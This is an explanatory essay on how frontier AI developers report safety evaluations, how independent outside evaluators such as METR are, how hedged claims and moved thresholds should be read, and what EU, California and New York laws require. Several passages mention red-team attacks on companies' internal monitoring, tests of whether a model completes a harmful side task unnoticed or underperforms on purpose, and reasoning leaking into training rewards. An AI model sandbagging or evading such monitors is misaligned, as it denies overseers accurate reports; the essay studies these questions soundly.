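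Much less is publicly known about the terms for testing individual models. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Employees of METR and Apollo Research contributed to the paper, so some contributors probably know such contracts well, though they have an interest in better terms.

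Outsiders mostly have to infer the terms from what evaluators publish. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, including a weakness it had found in an early version's refusals, so OpenAI either allowed this or had no right to prevent it. OpenAI itself described Apollo's three days of testing GPT-6 Astra in the model's system card. AISI published its own account of the incident with Claude Mythos 5. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies and don't need a developer's money, but AISI still needs a developer's consent to test a model before release, as its exclusion from the tests of Mythos 5.1 shows.

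### Who writes the summary in the system card?

Many readers will see an outside evaluator's findings only as a short passage in the system card. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says it drafted this passage, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for this work. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, but also ran its own tests of the model over ten business days. Apollo also wrote its statement about Opus 4.6 jointly with Anthropic, and in that statement it declined to give a verdict.

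An evaluator's approval should keep false statements out of such a passage, but it is less likely to prevent changes in emphasis. An editor can move a caveat to the end or replace "we could not test" with "we did not test" without making the passage false. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's edits to the Mythos 5.1 text changed its emphasis in ways like these, because the first draft isn't public.

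METR was more open when it reviewed the February *Risk Report*. After Anthropic proposed changes to that report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original. It could do the same with system cards by publishing its first draft beside the agreed text. That would take little work and would probably discourage heavy editing.

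The table compares the arrangements whose terms METR has described in some detail.

| Publication | Could a company block it? | What could a company change or remove? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently at an early stage | Non-public information about itself | Some supporting details removed |
| METR's summary for the Mythos 5.1 card, 1 September 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic could edit the text | METR approved the final version |
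| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part | No redactions |
| METR's assessment of research speed, 5 November 2026 | Not its conclusions | Any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

### Is METR independent enough?

Better terms matter less if the evaluator is reluctant to criticise the company. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators such as METR, citing as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

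Gyges's most serious objection is about social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. According to its *About* page, METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments. Disclosure is better than silence, but the ties remain and readers can't judge how much they matter. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be more convincing than METR's own assurances.

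The financial objection is weaker. METR takes no payment from AI companies, whereas accounting firms are paid by the companies they audit. METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But Gyges points to an indirect connection through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

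METR's rule on donations covers the companies' employees but not their investors, so it wouldn't exclude this money. But METR probably doesn't depend on the grant. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could lose $10 million and keep working.

Free tokens are a bigger difficulty. Developers sell the use of their models in units called tokens, and METR uses "significant" amounts of them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges thinks they are worth millions of dollars. METR could perhaps use its donations to buy tokens for public models, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and METR comes much closer to meeting the financial part than the operational part.

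Gyges is also right that METR is small. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges believes only a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations, which may be too pessimistic, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Even so, Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. That was enough to investigate one question in depth, but not to supervise a company the size of Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, which may ease the shortage of staff.

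### What METR's disagreements show

Gyges wrote before the October terms and the November assessment, so METR's later conduct partly tests the argument. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and readers learned that the company's private report was less confident than its public one. Brinsa could compare the private and public wording only because someone, presumably METR, had published the private wording. Anthropic had the right to redact it and evidently did not.

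METR had also been critical earlier in the year, when it found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar weaknesses in OpenAI's system, after a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks on it. METR would not have published these findings if it only wanted to please the companies.

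However, in both of its reviews on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk and criticised only Anthropic's argument or its reading of the threshold. METR may well have been right, but these disagreements only embarrassed Anthropic somewhat and did not threaten a product. The hardest test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Apollo came close to that in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 and its advice became public. METR has not yet been in that position with Anthropic.

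Gyges treats METR's lack of legal authority as the least of the problems, but it may be the hardest to fix. METR can publish criticism, but it can't compel Anthropic to answer a question or delay a release. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, and Anthropic might lose only some of its reputation. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor. These would help, but a company could still refuse to hire any auditor unless somebody required it to.

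Evaluators can be useful even without such powers. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR, before METR had published anything about them. Gyges's argument therefore works better against the comparison with a bank supervisor than against METR's findings. METR's ties and its need for access give it reasons to go easy on Anthropic, which makes its criticism more credible. Its agreement deserves more caution, especially when it depends on evidence that nobody else can see.

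## Do hedged safety claims inform readers or protect developers?

Outsiders rarely see all the evidence behind a release, so they depend heavily on how the developer words its conclusions. A hedge can help them by showing how far to trust a conclusion. Critics say it also gives the developer an excuse if the conclusion is wrong. They also complain that developers change their thresholds, present judgments as if they were measurements, and publish too little evidence for others to check.

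### Can anyone prove a hedge wrong?

In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. If someone later showed that the model was above it, Anthropic could answer that it had never claimed to be sure. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that when companies' safety policies make vague commitments, it is hard to tell whether the companies have kept them.

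When a developer states its confidence as a number, readers can check it against a long record, whereas no number of mistakes would contradict "some uncertainty". Suppose a developer makes 20 separate judgments and is 90% sure of each. If its confidence is justified, it should get about two wrong, and there is only about a 1% chance that it would get six or more wrong. Six mistakes would therefore be a good reason to stop trusting its stated confidence. A single mistake wouldn't be enough, just as one rainy day doesn't refute a forecast that gave a 90% chance of dry weather.

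Such a record would be hard to build even with numbers, because a developer that has already applied the safeguards may never find out whether the model needed them.

Some hedges are informative even though nothing could refute them. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares release documents from four companies and praises a caveat that OpenAI attached to its 2024 model o1. OpenAI warned that its tests gave a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. Any ability users discovered later would be consistent with that warning, but readers still learned that the tests were likely to understate the risk and what might reveal the error.

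*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the tests in the Claude 4 system card might not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a misaligned model. Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist infers that Anthropic stopped training once enough of the tests came out well. If so, the released model was bound to pass most of them, whether or not it was safe.

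Testing many checkpoints can greatly raise the chance that a flawed model passes. Suppose a developer tests 20 flawed checkpoints, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one passes. The real figure could be lower because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, but training that aims at the test could push it higher.

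Developers need to test during training to tell whether a repair has worked, but they can reduce the problem by keeping some tests back until the end and letting outsiders bring their own. Mowshowitz applies the same idea to the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, arguing that good results on those eight are weak evidence about other dangers if the company designed its defences around them.

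### When the threshold moves

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to define ASL-4, the safeguard level above ASL-3, "by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had still not publicly defined ASL-4 and may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

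An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". After Lovely published the article, the company correctly added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely correctly answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds, and that the new policy lacked them.

Anthropic's changelog shows that the company had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. It gave a sensible reason, that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the entry for that date on Anthropic's web page of policy versions mentions only the new promise. Lovely found the removal discussed in a marked-up PDF linked from that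 page.

One reader of Lovely's article asked whether the hedge on Opus 4 meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its promise. The promise applied once Anthropic "reached" ASL-3, and Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic did not make this argument in the replies that Lovely reports. The question still matters, because a developer that never says a threshold has been crossed can avoid every promise that depends on crossing it.

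About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A comment under Lovely's article calls this the more significant retreat. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes mainly from many people getting an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but when a company relaxes a standard days before it first has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has understood the threat better or was going to miss the standard.

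Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Under the 2023 policy, a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3. The new version made this a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique of the new version, objected that "practically nothing is predefined" and that the company had not explained the change. However, the changelog briefly explains that Anthropic no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

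### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. It took effect on 26 May 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and shortly before it released Mythos 5. Many people learned of the change only from the August *Risk Report*. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

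According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in the same report that its models may give such attackers significant uplift, meaning extra help, but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old wording, "significantly help", under which Anthropic would at least have had to explain why its models did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the threat better. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to AI companies' terms, notes that the company called the revision a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, in April, offers some support for this. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, lists the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold. One was that it could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough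 to replace an expert.

Before it put the standard into its policy, Anthropic seems to have already been asking whether a model could replace experts. This makes the change look less like a way to avoid an awkward result. It also means that anyone who relied on the published wording before May had the wrong idea of what would count as crossing the threshold.

The new version is clearer in some ways. Anthropic now says the well-funded team in its definition might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. It compares the team's position with what it would be if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. It also gives "hundreds" as an example of the number of world-leading specialists. However, "significantly help" is vague, since a good textbook helps too. Mowshowitz considers the narrower definition a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring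 other ways a model could make new weapons easier to develop.

The change had little effect on the filters. Anthropic expanded its biology safeguards in June anyway, which is most of what its policy requires of the company itself above this threshold. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own security is still at ASL-3. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have drawn attention to a gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it does.

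Rules have to change as people learn more about the risks, and a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to adopt a strict one. Stelling and colleagues reasonably suggest that developers log and justify each change, because otherwise outsiders can't distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. Anthropic keeps such a log, but an entry like "to better track the threat model of concern" is too brief for readers to tell which one occurred. Anthropic could have shown whether the change mattered by publishing its verdict on Mythos 5 under both the old and new wordings.

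Mowshowitz no longer takes the rules literally "in either direction". He expects companies to get around a rule when a model crosses a threshold harmlessly, but also to act when a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. If he is right, moving thresholds are less dangerous than they look, but the public has to trust the company's judgment rather than its written rules. He made a similar point in February in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he observed that Anthropic could change the rewritten policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust".

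### Judgment that looks like measurement

A system card full of scores can suggest that the scores determined the conclusion. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic never said in the Fable and Mythos 5.2 card which score would have put the model over the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* had made the same complaint in 2025, arguing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

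OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* points out that OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and did well enough on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below its threshold, or what result would have put it above.

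Anthropic supported its hedged claim about Claude Opus 4 with a number. In a trial, people with the model did 2.53 times as well at planning a biological attack as people without it. According to *AI and biological risk*, the company considered this low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out the need for ASL-3. This is more informative than "cannot rule out" alone, but readers would still want to know how low the figure would have had to be to rule out that need, and how high to confirm it.

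Developers sometimes fail to explain their confidence, not just their doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor in some versions of a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. A low score is reassuring only if the model was really trying. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic expressed confidence that the score was real without explaining why.

Anthropic has a serious argument against fixing scores in advance. In October 2024, it replaced prespecified tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It argued that tests chosen early may miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its 2026 policy, the company acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will be decisive.

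Anthropic's own experience supports this. Its 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer so that a model that passed its tests could be scaled up considerably without reaching a danger level. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. The sixfold figure had implied a precision that the science did not support.

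A developer could publish a cutoff score above which it would have to explain in detail why it had not declared the threshold crossed. The score wouldn't have to settle the question by itself, and the developer could change the cutoff later, as long as it did so before testing the next model. Uncertainty about the right number shouldn't prevent this, since OpenAI already publishes "indicative thresholds" for its hardest biology tests while admitting that they are difficult to set.

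### How much can readers check?

Stelling and colleagues, all from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

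| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the largest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. A developer that hasn't said how much risk is too much can call almost any remaining risk acceptable.

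The scores have some limitations. The researchers assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and gave credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality. They also acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study, so a score of 34% partly measures distance from SaferAI's own ideal. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The 54% is more persuasive than the low median because each practice behind it already exists at some company.

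Published test results are often incomplete too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 AI models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same thing, the outside group supplied these details 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. Most of these tests measure general ability rather than danger, so the figures show that reporting is routinely poor, but not how often a safety verdict was wrong.

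Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that safety claims about the most capable models reverse the usual practice in machine learning, where researchers expect more openness from a paper that makes a more important claim. They call this an "evidential inversion". By their assessment, outsiders can readily repeat a standard image-recognition result but have almost no way to trace how a developer reached an overall conclusion about risk.

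These grades are the authors' own judgments, and "near zero" is too harsh for the best recent cards, in which developers describe many tests and scores in detail. An outsider still couldn't rerun most of the tests related to dangerous weapons. The paper uses Claude Mythos Preview as its example because its authors know of no case in which a developer cooperated more. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies tested the model, but nobody outside the company could reproduce the main safety claims.

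Developers can reply that full openness would be dangerous. A complete set of questions and correct answers about making a pathogen would help an attacker. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, and that METR and the company's internal reviewers had seen everything it removed.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the part of this argument that concerns danger, and they propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference:

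- Authors publish everything needed to repeat the test if this creates no serious risk.
- If publication would be dangerous, authors show the material to confidential reviewers and publish a summary.
- If even confidential review is impossible, authors may describe the result but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

The last rule is the most useful because it weakens a claim when nobody outside the company can check the evidence. It would not cover system cards, which developers publish themselves, but readers can still use it to judge them. By that standard, a confident verdict that only the company's staff have examined deserves less weight than a cautious one that METR has checked.

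### The case for admitting doubt

All these criticisms apply at least as strongly to a developer that sounds certain. If the tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, "we are not sure" is the accurate answer. Readers who know about the doubt can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, which they would have no reason to do if they were falsely reassured.

Critics can also discourage developers from publishing their doubts. Suppose two developers have the same doubts, and only one publishes them. If journalists and politicians treat the published doubts as proof of greater danger, the quiet developer looks safer, and the open one has a reason to write less next time. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because it had become less certain, most of the news coverage led with the increase. The Next Web, which concentrated on the missing bioweapon filters, noted that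 no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that doesn't show the rivals' filters were working.

Mowshowitz's view is useful evidence because he is one of the harshest readers of these documents. "At first I was skeptical," he wrote of the risk reports in August 2026. "It turns out I was wrong." Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. For example, it had accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their training rewards in about 5% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. This makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more of these leaks after believing it had fixed almost all of them.

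The report did not persuade him that the models were safe. Its arguments were weaker than he had expected, so reading it made him modestly less confident that the risk was low. He still considered the report a moderately positive sign overall, assuming Anthropic wasn't hiding the worst. This is good evidence that the report informed readers, since a company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to publish so much that a critic could use against it.

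According to The Next Web, Anthropic let Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with internal records, then published the model's criticisms. These were that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fixing the problems. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but publishing the criticisms let readers see which section to distrust.

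### Four tests of a useful hedge

Not every hedge deserves credit, since "some uncertainty" is easy for a company to write. To separate a useful hedge from an empty one, a reader can check whether it specifies what is unknown, how large the doubt is, and what finding would change the verdict. The reader can also check whether the hedge changes what the developer does.

Developers can put numbers on even very uncertain risks. Mowshowitz reports that in August, Anthropic broke down the chance of a catastrophe from new biological weapons. It estimated a 1 to 10% chance that a given group would try to make one, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that the weapon would then be used or escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches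 the two overall figures Mowshowitz mentions.

He thinks these estimates are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental escape and the chance that a large country would try. Because the estimates are numbers, he could say which ones he disputed and why, which nobody can do when a risk is described only as "low".

The table applies the four tests to statements from three developers. The Google wording is as Samadi reports it.

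| Statement | What is unknown? | How large is the doubt? | What would change the verdict? | What did the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" | Whether the model could automate AI research | Growing, with no figure | Not stated | Published a sabotage report that its policy did not yet require |
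| OpenAI on o3, April 2025: "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" | Whether the model could help novices create known biological threats | Close to the threshold, with no figure | Not stated | Applied the safeguards for High to a later model that year |
| Google on Gemini 3 Pro: "did not reach any Critical Capability Levels" | No doubt stated | Not stated | Levels defined in a separate report | Released the model as below every level |

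Anthropic's statement served readers best because it led Anthropic to act. The company's policy at the time required a written case about misalignment only for models above the threshold. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a similar report anyway. The statement was vague about how much doubt Anthropic had, but readers could examine the report and METR could review it.

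OpenAI's statement names the danger more precisely and shows that o3 was close to the threshold. It would have been much more useful if it had included the score needed to cross it. Google's statement has no hedge, so it fails the first two tests, although Google may have had good reason to be sure. Samadi finds the short model card hard to interpret without the longer safety report, where Google defines the levels and gives the basis for its conclusion.

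Meta took another approach with Muse Spark, released in 2026. According to Samadi, the company judged that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The word "probably" matters less here because Meta acted as if the danger was real. The important uncertainty is whether the safeguards work, and Meta would need to state how large that uncertainty is and what failure would make it withdraw the model.

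A hedge that passed all four tests could still be short. For example, a developer could write, "We think there is a 5 to 15% chance that this model can replace a leading specialist in designing a new pathogen. We would conclude that it can if expert graders rated any non-specialist team's plan above 6 out of 10 for feasibility. We will keep the stricter biology filters on until we have repeated the trial." The figures might be wrong, but a critic could dispute them, and anyone could check later whether the developer had done what it said it would.

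## What do laws and reporting standards require developers to say?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on what developers of the most capable AI models must disclose. None of these laws requires developers to quantify their uncertainty. The EU's rules come closest, because developers must explain their uncertainties to a regulator, but the public may see only a summary. The two American laws deal more with what developers publish and require much less detail.

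### The European code and who has signed it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models make possible. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which shows one way to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the relevant chapter, on safety and security.

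Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the companies that have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies. For companies that signed, following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

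A developer that signs must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report resembles a system card, but the AI Office gets it without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model.

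Several of the required contents concern uncertainty. The developer has to:

- justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- describe the limitations of its safeguards
- supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

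Critics faulted Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards for not stating what result would have changed the verdict. The second item on this list covers something similar. The samples would also let the AI Office judge a test for itself, which it can't do from a table of scores.

The code is much less strict about how developers express the risk itself. They must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but Samwald and colleagues accept a rating such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, as well as a range of percentages. Anthropic's rating of "low" would therefore be in an acceptable format, but the AI Office would have to ask what the company meant by it.

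### How a safety margin works

A developer must also define measurable risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, including at least one the model has not reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must leave a safety margin. This margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its ability, and that people find ways around the safeguards.

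METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes an example of a "measurable" tier. A model reaches this tier when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and does so half of the time. METR warns that the template doesn't represent its own recommendations and might not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

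Suppose a developer's tests put a new model at five hours. The developer thinks better elicitation could raise that by 40%, to seven hours, and that improvements after release could raise it another 20%, to 8.4 hours. With that margin, the model counts as in the tier, although it scored well below it. Another developer might allow a total margin of only 10%, get 5.5 hours, and conclude that the model was safely below the tier.

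The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so it doesn't establish which developer is right. But each developer would have to give the AI Office the details of its margin, and a regulator who reads several reports can see whose margins are unusually small.

The code suggests that developers consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. For example, Anthropic's mistaken February rating for known chemical and biological weapons would be a good reason to use a wider margin the next time a rating depends on the same classifiers.

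Under the code, a developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. A developer may therefore have to act because of uncertainty alone, so the code is stricter on this point than the main text of Anthropic's policy.

### Twenty business days

Appendix 3.4 of the code requires that the people who test a model have time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. The requirement applies to the developer's own staff, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outside evaluators. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the 20 in the example.

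A short window isn't automatically a breach, because the figure is an example of adequate time rather than a fixed minimum, and "most" allows exceptions. A quick rerun of an automated test may need only a few days. But a developer must describe in its Model Report what access and resources it gave evaluators, so one that allowed only three days can expect to have to justify it.

Developers must have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Such a model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks or create a materially different danger, so a new flagship model would rarely qualify. The second is for a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. It may proceed without them, but must treat their absence as a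 further source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the rules on responsible disclosure, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This gives them a firmer right to publish than METR had under its older agreements, but it covers tests of released models, not reviews of a company's confidential documents.

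A developer must update its Model Report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better method of testing. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could describe its doubts frankly to the AI Office and still publish a system card that hardly mentions them.

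### What the EU can enforce now

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date, such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures, and in serious cases ask a developer to withdraw a model.

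The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* makes it a separate offence to intentionally or negligently answer a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) pointed out that a company could be fined for such an answer alone, even if its model is safe.

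Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if those fail. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

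The new powers matter most when a company is reluctant. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. The EU can now demand such access. How useful this is depends partly on whether its staff have time to question what they receive, including the doubts developers explain in unredacted reports. In a 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who drafted the chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

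### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

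The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and whether outside evaluators took part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a duty of every frontier developer. ZwillGen's reading seems better, because companies make these assessments under the safety framework that the law requires of large developers. A system card can satisfy these duties, so the law now requires part of what leading companies already did.

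SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a developer must disclose their involvement "if any", so one that used none could comply by saying so. The law also sets no minimum time for outside evaluation, so a developer could give an evaluator only two days.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

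New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that large developers face heavier requirements. The amended act has its own ban on false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

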